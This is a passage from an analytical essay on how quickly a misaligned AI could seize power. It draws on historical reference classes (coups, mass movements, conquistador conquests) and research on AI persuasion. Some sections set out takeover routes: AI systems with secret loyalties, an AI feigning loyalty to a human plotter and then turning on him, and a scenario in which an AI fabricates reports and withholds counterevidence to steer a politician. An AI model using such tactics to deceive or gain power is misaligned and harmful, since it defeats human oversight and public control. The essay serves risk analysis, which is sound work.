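The sociologist Rodney Stark applied this kind of reasoning to early Christianity in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in the year 300, and calculated that this required growth of about 40% a decade. In the formula, r is ln(1.4)/10, or about 0.0336 a year, and growing from 1,000 to 6.3 million takes ln(6,300)/0.0336, or about 260 years. Stark chose the rate to fit the endpoints, so the agreement is not evidence that growth was steady. The example still shows which quantities matter. Starting with 2,000 Christians would have saved about 21 years, whereas doubling r would have saved 130.

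When a movement grows exponentially, needing fewer people saves less time than one might expect. Growing from 10 people to 1,000 takes 6.6 doublings, and growing from 10 to 10 million takes 19.9. Cutting the target from 10 million to 1,000, a factor of ten thousand, therefore saves only two-thirds of the time. Keeping the target at 10 million and doubling three times as fast would save just as much. A group of 10 would need 137 years to reach 1,000 at Stark's rate, but could reach 10 million in about three and a half years at the Bolsheviks' 1917 rate.

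The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a movement's early growth the campaign data may leave out. A movement that grew at a steady percentage rate from 10 people to 10 million would spend the first third of that time below 1,000 people, too small to be counted as a campaign in NAVCO. If the campaign lasted three years, the growth before it would have taken another year and a half. The African National Congress's forty years suggest that the early stage can be much longer when growth is not steady.

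Constant growth is a reasonable assumption when existing members bring in new ones. It doesn't fit an AI that needs the cooperation of five particular people, because the time depends on how hard each of them is to reach and persuade. It also doesn't fit an AI that can talk to millions of people at once, since it could do so without any existing followers. The main point of the objection to the movement comparison is that an AI could need fewer people, but an AI that still needed many might save as much time by recruiting them faster.

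### How much of the delay recruitment explains

On Stark's account, recruitment explains almost all of the time early Christianity took to rise, but it explains much less of the time the Bolsheviks took. At the Bolsheviks' 1917 growth rate, a group of 10 would have reached 350,000 members in about two years and seven months, whereas the Bolsheviks took fourteen years. For most of that time, few people wanted to join. Because a crisis raises the growth rate, recruiting slowly and waiting for a crisis were largely the same thing.

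A party that needed no members would not have had to wait until people were willing to join, which is a good defense of Premise 1. But the crises also weakened the people who held power. By October 1917 the Russian government had few soldiers willing to defend it, and in January 1933 German conservatives with little popular support of their own thought they could use Hitler's mass following. In Peru in 2000, protesters forced out President Alberto Fujimori within months, but only after television showed a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman. Williamson considers that scandal necessary but not sufficient for Fujimori's fall.

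So Premise 1 is right that the need for followers slowed these movements, but it is too strong if it means that they took so long mainly because recruiting people takes time. An AI that needed no followers would not have to wait for a crisis to make people join. It might still have to wait for one to divide or weaken those in power, unless it could get around them while they were strong and united.

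## How few people past seizures of power have needed

If defections matter more to a movement than the size of its crowd, someone who can win over soldiers and officials directly may not need a crowd. People have seized power without one in coups, where insiders turn part of the state against its ruler, and in some conquests, where a small force of outsiders took over a much larger society. Both look far quicker than the rise of the Bolsheviks or the Nazis, although part of the difference depends on the starting date chosen for each.

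### What counts as a coup

Most recent research on coups builds on a list by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. Their paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), defines a coup attempt as an illegal, open effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the serving head of government. This excludes a police revolt over poor food rations in Nepal, which was a mutiny because the police were not trying to remove the prime minister. It also excludes the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979, which was an invasion, and a Thai general's blunt advice in 2008 that his prime minister resign, which was legal. Popular uprisings don't count either, but an event can qualify even if nobody dies.

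Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier datasets containing 2,141 possible coups, then removed duplicates and events that did not qualify or that they could not verify. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, counts 245 successes up to 2024. The total may still change, because Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

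Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If so, the success rate of one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how weak governments are. If governments became harder to overthrow, there would be fewer attempts, but about half of them might still succeed. An AI that tried to seize power at a random moment could not expect even odds. Capozza's argument also implies that many plotters wait for an opening, as the Bolsheviks did, and the lists of coups do not record how long.

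### How long a coup lasts

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". It excludes cases such as the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz require ten days because reactions at home and abroad can still undo a coup in its second week. The choice makes little difference to the totals. For 1950 to 2017, Albrecht and his co-authors list 477 attempts and 229 successes, compared with 475 and 235 in Powell and Thyne's data.

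Neither threshold measures how long the seizure took. A common rule of thumb is that an attempt lasting more than 48 hours usually fails. Powell and Thyne's list can't confirm this because it gives each attempt's date and outcome but not its length in hours. Individual cases suggest that the open phase of an attempt is short. In Niger in August 2026, soldiers fought loyal forces across the capital for several hours before the government regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

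Even if the rule is accurate, it doesn't show that delay causes failure. A coup that meets no resistance is over on the first day, so the attempts still undecided on the third day are the ones that met resistance. Some of those become civil wars. The Spanish generals who rose against their government in July 1936 failed to take Madrid or Barcelona and won power only after a war that lasted two years and eight months. A list of coups would include this either as a failure or as a success with the wrong duration.

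Holding power for a week is also much less than the irreversible control that ends an AI takeover. The Council on Foreign Relations advises American officials that they can reverse a coup if they act quickly and the ousted leader keeps enough support. Once the new rulers have consolidated their position, it recommends bargaining with them instead. A coup can therefore meet the seven-day rule before its leaders have consolidated power.

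### Why a few officers can move an army

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers the best-known explanation of how a small group can take control of a far larger army. Singh compiled data on coups around the world and conducted hundreds of hours of interviews about attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) describes the three theories that the book compares. The first treats coups as battles, which the side with more firepower should win, and the second treats them as elections, which the side with more support among soldiers or the public should win. Singh argues for the third, that coups are mostly coordination games, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do.

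An officer who hears that a coup has begun usually can't tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. His own politics may matter less to him than being on the winning side. So each officer tries to guess what the others will do, and the plotters need to convince all of them that nearly everyone else has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, the plotters can do this by bluffing, leading senior officers to believe that most of the army has defected when it has not.

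A simplified calculation shows why beliefs have such a large effect. Let p be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Let C be what he loses if he joins and it fails, and G what he loses if he stays loyal and the government falls. Joining is the safer choice when

p > C / (C + G)

Suppose failed plotters face execution while defeated loyalists only lose their jobs, so that joining a coup that fails is four times as bad as staying loyal when one succeeds. An officer should then join only if he puts the chance of success above 80%. If ten such officers command an army and all believe the chance is 90%, all ten join and the coup succeeds. If they all believe it is 70%, none joins and it fails. The officers have the same weapons and political opinions in both cases, and only their expectations of success differ.

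This is why plotters have traditionally headed for the radio station. A broadcast reaches every officer, and each officer knows the others are listening. War on the Rocks compares the method to the old trick of winning over a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your supporters and persuading him that the vote is already decided.

The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 shows how the method can go wrong, since expectations that shift within an hour can shift back just as fast. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, so nobody could tell who was behind the coup. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan used it to address the country. Officers who had been wondering whether the government was finished could see that it was not.

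Public opinion seems to matter little at this stage. In a review of Singh's book for Good Authority, a political scientist recalls predicting that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule. After Singh objected, the reviewer accepted that opinion before a coup poorly predicts whether people will support it afterwards.

### Insiders succeed more often

The coordination theory implies that coup plotters have an advantage if other officers already expect to obey them. To test whether position matters, Albrecht and colleagues compared coups by elite officers with coups by combat officers. Elite officers are soldiers who already belong to the political leadership, such as defence ministers, heads of the army or navy, and members of a ruling military council. Combat officers are everyone else. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat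 officers in 29%.

The researchers classified officers by political position as well as rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel outside the political elite, led the Egyptian coup of 1952, so they classified it as a combat officers' coup even though a general, Mohamed Naguib, took part. When Nasser moved against Naguib in 1954, he was still a colonel but sat on the ruling council, so they classified that as an elite coup.

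Firepower can't easily explain the gap, because majors and colonels command the fighting units, whereas many generals work in offices and have to act through others. But generals can make a coup look like an accomplished fact. Some of the gap probably reflects selection. A defence minister can find out how other commanders feel and quietly drop a hopeless plan, which then never enters the data, while a captain may discover how little support he has only after he has started. Plotters in high office can also fail, as they did in the Soviet Union in 1991, when they included the defence minister, the vice-president and the head of the KGB.

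This evidence only partly helps the objection to the movement comparison. It supports the idea that a few key people can replace a mass following, but combat officers are insiders too, with weapons and men who obey them, and they still fail about seven times in ten. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes attempts by people with no position in the state.

### The years before the coup

An officer has to be promoted before he can lead a coup, and promotion is slow. Nasser became an officer in 1938. He and a few others formed the Free Officers, a secret group within the army, in about 1949. On the night of 22 July 1952 the group took control of Cairo with, by most accounts, fewer than a hundred officers, and King Farouk abdicated three days later. Nasser pushed Naguib out of the presidency in November 1954. Depending on the starting point, Nasser's seizure of power took one night,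 about three years or fourteen years, and he needed two more years to secure his position.

About three years is the fairest figure to compare with an AI's takeover time. Nasser's earlier career would count only if he had joined the army in order to overthrow the king. Similarly, the time an AI took to gain wide access would count only if it had to work its way into that position. If a company or government had already given it that access for ordinary business reasons, people would have completed the slowest step for it before the takeover began.

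For most coups, nobody knows how long the plotting lasted. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for arrests. That is sensible for their purpose, but it leaves out the planning stage, which may have taken much longer than the coup itself, and any plots that the authorities discovered in time or the plotters abandoned.

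The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a wider definition of a coup, counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt between 1945 and early 2026. Of the coups that were launched, 54% succeeded. If we count the conspiracies as failures, the rate falls to 41%, and the true figure must be lower, since a plot that stays secret and comes to nothing leaves no record. Each extra conversation risks exposing the plot, so human plotters have a strong reason to keep their numbers small and act quickly.

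### Supporters, key people and everyone else

The hundred officers who seized power in Egypt still needed other people to collect taxes and run the trains. The number of people a seizure of power "needs" therefore depends on which of at least three groups we count. Active supporters work to bring the new ruler to power. Key people can grant or block control. Everyone else only has to comply, which for most of them means going to work as usual.

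*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, has more exact terms for the middle group. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition can include millions of people. Under a military junta, each may be a few dozen officers. A ruler falls when enough of the winning coalition defects to a rival. Mass movements and coups both have to break up the existing coalition, but the people who carry out a coup do it from inside.

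A small winning coalition can be hard to take over, even though a challenger has few people to persuade. In selectorate theory, a member who defects can't be sure of a place in the next ruler's coalition. If the selectorate has S members and a ruler needs W of them, the chance of a place is roughly W/S. With 1,000 eligible people and a coalition of 50, a defector gives up a secure position for a one-in-twenty chance of getting it back. With 80 eligible people and a coalition of the same size, the chance is better than three in five. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large pool therefore tend to stay loyal. A challenger might reach fifty people in an afternoon but need much longer to persuade them to take that risk, unless the challenger can make promises that they believe.

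The third group can also stop a coup. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Trade unions called a general strike, many officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and after four days he gave up. Kapp had taken the government buildings without millions of supporters, but he still needed millions of people not to resist. Coup leaders don't have to recruit these people, because people comply by default until somebody organises them to stop. A quick coup therefore doesn't show that the public was irrelevant.

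How readily people comply depends on what they are used to. Anderson distinguishes countries where bloodless coups are almost routine from countries such as Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with a long tradition of elected government. He thinks that once soldiers have seized power, the new regime's long-run problem is usually legitimacy. Egyptians in 1952 were used to obeying a government and mostly kept doing so after the coup. People have no such experience of obeying an AI, though an AI that ruled through human officials might not have to ask people to obey it.

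### Conquest by small forces

The Spanish and Portuguese commanders of the early sixteenth century started as foreigners, whereas coup leaders start inside the state, so the commanders are a closer match for an AI that nobody has put in charge of anything. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses them to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with only a modest advantage in technology, little knowledge of the place and quarrels among its own leaders. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

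Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 by Kokotajlo's figures. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then had to march back to the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and the city fell that August.

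Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, and captured him there. He gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and ruled through others. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to take the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo dates the plan to 1506 and its completion to 1513.

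Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. This explanation weakens the case for speed, since Kokotajlo's dates for the conquests leave out the decades of practice that made them quick. An AI would have no experience of taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefit, but that remains an open question.

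The durations also change a good deal with the choice of start and end.

| Commander | Own force | Short count | Longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 | 2 years 4 months, from landing to the fall of Tenochtitlan | 4 years, from the first Spanish expedition to Mexico in 1517 |
| Pizarro | 168 | About 18 months, from arrival to the capture of Cuzco, the capital | 48 years, from his first expedition in 1524 to the end of Inca resistance in 1572 |
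| Afonso | About 1,000 | 7 years, from plan to completion on Kokotajlo's dates | 9 years, to the final capture of Hormuz in 1515 |

The longer count is better for Afonso. In 1513 he attacked Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it. He had captured Hormuz, which controlled the entrance to the Persian Gulf, in 1507, but soon lost it and did not secure it until 1515. Neither count is quite right for Peru. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, besieged Cuzco with a large army and came close to retaking it, so the Inca could still have reversed the conquest four years after Pizarro arrived. The small state that Manco's followers held in the mountains until 1572 was probably too weak to do so.

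### Disease, allies and forgotten failures

Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease had beaten the American empires. He replied that smallpox did not reach the Aztecs until Cortés was well into his campaign, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Historians agree with him on the timing in Mexico. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and it reached the capital after he had fled. But it killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking the throne, and many of the city's defenders before the siege began.

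In Peru, an epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped the Spanish by creating chaos they could exploit. Population figures support him up to a point, since even an empire of millions that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have outnumbered Pizarro's men by more than a thousand to one. But an empire that has lost its ruler and split in two is weaker than its remaining population suggests. Like the Bolsheviks in 1917, Pizarro benefited from a crisis he had not caused, though unlike them he arrived during it by chance.

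The allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force conquered an empire. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had between 80 and 200 local warriors for every Spaniard. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), treats the idea that a handful of Europeans did the conquering as a myth. He has also questioned whether Cortés ruled through a captive emperor, a story that comes largely from Cortés's own letters to the king of Spain. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, though Kokotajlo describes it as thinking about rebellion. Tlaxcala allied with Cortés in September 1519, five months after he landed.

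Cortés did have a mass following, but unlike the Bolsheviks, he got it through an alliance. He fought the Tlaxcalans and negotiated with their rulers, who brought an army that already existed. The formula for steady growth doesn't apply to a case like this, because Cortés didn't have to convert tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans one at a time. His alliance also suggests a weaker version of Premise 2 that may be easier to defend. An AI might need a great many people and still get them quickly, if it could win over the leaders of organisations whose members do as they are told. The Tlaxcalan rulers had their own reasons to fight, and the Spanish later broke the treaties they had made with them.

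Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquerors from the same corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that there were no comparable failures to leave out because the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas. He had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing. He predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, then found Afonso. This is better than choosing all three for their outcomes, but he was looking for a success, and a search for failures would have found some too.

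In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, but he died on the way and the expedition conquered no territory. In Yucatán the Spanish began their campaign against the Maya in 1527, took about twenty years to control the north, and did not defeat the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Kokotajlo is right that none of these opponents was a great empire, but the larger and richer societies fell faster. The Aztecs and the Incas each had a capital and a ruler whom others were used to obeying. The Maya of Yucatán had many small states, so capturing one ruler did not give the Spanish control of the others.

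Power today is also spread across many states, which sometimes come to each other's aid. One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why small organisations don't take over countries now, and suggested that leading nations might punish any that tried. In late 2025, an attempted coup in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, ADF Magazine reports. An AI that took control of one government would have to deal with the others, one after another or all at once, before its takeover became irreversible.

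### Coups and conquests as reference classes

The two classes do very differently on the four criteria for a reference class.

| Criterion | Coups | Conquests by small forces |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate-limiting step | Possibly, if an AI works through insiders, but the data omit the time spent gaining position and plotting | Possibly, if an AI wins over leaders who bring their followers with them |
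| Defined before looking at outcomes | Yes, by scholars with no interest in AI | No |
| Includes failures | Open attempts, but not abandoned or secret plots | No |
| Enough cases | More than 490 | Three |

Coups are a much better reference class than mass movements, and they are good evidence for part of Premise 2. Insiders have removed a government without first building a mass movement more than two hundred times since 1950. But coups are poor evidence about how long a takeover would take, because the hours recorded in coup data cover only the last, public step, which is short when the slow work is already complete.

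The conquests cover more of the process because the commanders started outside the societies they took over, and even successful commanders usually needed years. Three cases, all successes, can't provide a base rate. A historian could build a proper reference class by listing every Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the period with its size, duration and result. Until someone does, looking at the stages of a coup separately gives a more useful estimate. Once enough of the right people expect a challenger to win, control of a state can change hands in a day or two. The time before that depends on how quickly the challenger can reach those people and change their expectations, which took Nasser about three years from inside the army.

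## Whether an AI could win over key people quickly

Unlike Nasser, an AI has no rank or old comrades in the army, but according to Premise 2 it could still gain control through a few key people. This would make a takeover fast only if the AI won their cooperation in much less time than a movement takes to grow, and kept it until people could no longer reverse the takeover.

### How AI could shrink a conspiracy

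The most detailed argument that AI lowers the number of people needed to seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did all that work, a ruler could do without human supporters. A general strike like the one that defeated Kapp in 1920 might then achieve very little.

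Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and persuasion, which the systems of early 2025 were far from doing. They identify three risk factors.

- Singular loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey one leader.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems seem to serve the law or the public but covertly serve a small group.
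- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials can use powerful AI that nobody else has.

They write about people who use AI to seize power, and they expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, who all have authority before the plot begins. A president can press the army to buy robots that obey presidential orders, and a chief executive can decide who gets to use a new model. A misaligned AI acting for itself has no such authority, so the risk factors don't all apply to it equally.

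| Risk factor | What a human plotter needs | What differs for a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | The authority to replace staff with obedient AI | People must choose to deploy the systems, and those systems must share the AI's goals or cooperate with it |
| Secret loyalty | A way to build the loyalty in without anyone noticing | Nobody has to build it in, because the AI already has goals its developers did not intend |
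| Exclusive access | The power to keep rivals away from the best systems | The AI always has its own abilities, but it can't stop its opponents from using similar systems |

Secret loyalty applies best to a misaligned AI, because one that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity already resembles a system with a secret loyalty, except that it serves its own goals instead of a person's. Forethought also describes how a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to successors it helps develop, and a misaligned AI might pass on its goals in the same way.

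Singular loyalty would do the most to remove the need for followers, but it depends on the slowest process, the handover of much of the work of armies and ministries to machines. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen overnight. If governments automate for ordinary reasons, the years this takes won't count towards takeover time, just as Nasser's promotions didn't.

A coup could also begin as a human plot and end as an AI takeover. The AI might fool the plotter by pretending to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. The AI would have needed very few people's cooperation, and the most important of them, the plotter, would have come to it for help.

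### The timetable of one scenario

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, AI Futures Project, October 2025) gives a dated scenario for a plot of this kind. In July 2027 the head of the leading AI company begins to fear that the government will push him aside. In August he secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to him, which Kastner says puts him in an essentially winning position. The government imposes oversight later that year, too late to stop him. His American rivals lose their computing power in early 2028, an ally wins the presidential election at the end of that year, and the public only gradually learns who is in charge.

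The decisive act therefore takes weeks, and open dominance comes more than a year later. Coups follow a similar pattern, with a short seizure of power and then a longer consolidation. But Kastner chose these dates rather than deriving them from measurements. He took the pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than actually occurred in its first year.

The scenario also starts very late in the process. The chief executive already runs a company with a commanding lead, which he founded years before the story begins. Nobody has to win him over, because he wants power and the AI is doing what he asks. Kastner assumes that developers have solved how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which rules out a misaligned AI. He points out, though, that an AI exploiting the chief executive, and later turning on him, would look basically identical from the outside. That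 version would be an AI takeover and could follow the same timetable, but only if an ambitious man already held the right job. We can't infer from the scenario how long an AI would need to win over a leader who had no wish to seize power.

### Trust without a sales pitch

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing thinks such leaders might not need much persuading either. Rushing thinks a persuasive AI would be more like an adviser than the salesman people tend to picture. Its advice would nearly always have been good, so trusting it would be in the leader's own interest. In his example, a politician learns to listen to the AI after dismissing its concerns about an infrastructure bill and seeing the state pay $40 million for emergency repairs.

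The AI later turns this politician against a longtime human adviser over about a month, without any great eloquence. It supports its accusation with a think-tank report it fabricated and emails from constituents, some of which it also fabricated. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. To the politician, the accusation looks no different from the many surprising things the AI has said that turned out to be true.

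Rushing answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. He replies that they already use it. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second objection is that people are stubborn. Rushing replies that leaders who distrust a very capable AI will lose out to leaders who rely on it. The third is that someone will expose the lie. He doubts that this would be enough, since tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, and an AI that summarises a leader's reading can leave the correction out.

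One reader of the essay replied that leaders already have advisers whose interests differ from theirs. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much. These experts have real influence over decisions but rarely control them, and democracies have survived them. The reader expected AI advisers to cause problems about as large, unless leaders could no longer follow the issues at all and had to defer. Rushing answered that a human expert can't advise hundreds of decision-makers at once or choose most of what they read, and that leaders have so far done most of the checking themselves.

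Rushing has in mind an AI that beats people at every job that can be done remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. The reader agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system, and disagreed mainly about whether to call this persuasion. That matters less for takeover time than the fact that an adviser gains trust slowly but can use it quickly. Papen needed only weeks to get Hindenburg to appoint Hitler, but he had won Hindenburg's confidence as chancellor the year before. An AI that had given honest advice for two years because that was its job might need only Rushing's month. If it had given the advice in order to gain power, the two years would also count toward the takeover time.

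### What the persuasion experiments measured

We have much better evidence about ordinary people than about leaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

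| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues and could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader in any group did better than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

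The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

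An advantage in volume matters less when there are only five people to persuade. A lobbyist who wants one minister's support can spend weeks on the case and hand over a written brief, whereas the human persuaders in the experiment had to write each message on the spot and could not paste in prepared text. The AI's lead over people was also a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and officials usually know more about their own field than the public does.

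In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. So the AI could also change what people did with their money, at least for small sums. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on actions, so an AI that changes an official's mind may still not get the official to act.

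The effects also faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It no longer had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The fading matters a good deal if the AI needs a general to stay loyal through a long consolidation of power, but much less if it needs someone to sign one order or grant one permission, because that person may not change their mind until it is too late. An AI that spoke to the same official every day might also keep renewing the effect, which studies of a single conversation can't test.

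Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came closer to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

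This is evidence against the idea that an AI could slowly and secretly convert its users. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This result applies less well to an adviser. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention economic policy, whereas a finance minister's AI would discuss it all day. A leader who asks an AI what to do has also voluntarily started something like the open conversation. Knowing that the AI is trying to persuade them may not protect leaders either. When *Just the Facts* (2026) told participants beforehand that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect.

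Key people might be harder to mislead than survey participants because they have advisers and rivals. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could strengthen the belief as well as weaken it, but a later correction reversed the harm. Most survey participants hear nothing more about the subject after the conversation ends. A minister who suddenly changes position, however, will hear from civil servants, party colleagues and journalists the same day, and some of them have their own AI systems. But Rushing worries that the AI would control the minister's inbox and could stop these corrections from arriving.

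Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues measured lasting loyalty or willingness to take serious risks. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a far smaller sacrifice than risking a career or a prison sentence. Neither team studied officials, who can consult advisers and have rivals watching for mistakes.

There is little sign so far of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it and found no evidence, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter, including the cost of reaching them, would cost $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform mass recruitment. Leaders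 have even less attention to spare than voters, but an AI that drafts their speeches and summarises their papers already has their attention. Election results also would not show whether an AI had quietly influenced a few officials.

### Attachment to AI systems

People can also become attached to an AI, and that attachment might last longer than a change of opinion. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how chatbots on six popular companion apps, which act as friends or partners, responded when users said goodbye. Some suggested that the user was leaving too early, and others offered a reason to stay. These tactics have a commercial explanation, since the companies earn more when people keep talking, but a misaligned AI could use them too. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many attached users protested that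 the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

*What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) compares chatbots to case officers, who recruit spies for intelligence agencies. It cites a review of cases in which long use of a chatbot fed a vulnerable person's delusions, partly because the chatbot mirrored the person's way of speaking. The comparison makes quick recruitment look less likely, since case officers often spend months or years cultivating one source. An AI could cultivate thousands of people at once, but it would still have to wait for each of them to trust it.

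At least one insider has already taken a risk for an AI. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing the company's chatbot LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 and came to believe that it was sentient. By June 2022 he had invited a lawyer to represent it and gone to the press, and in July Google fired him. So an AI much weaker than today's gained a committed supporter inside a large company in well under a year, apparently without trying to. But LaMDA gained no power from this, because Lemoine's managers did not share his belief and he could not overrule them. The people most easily won over may rarely be the ones with the authority to help.

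### An attempt to pressure one gatekeeper

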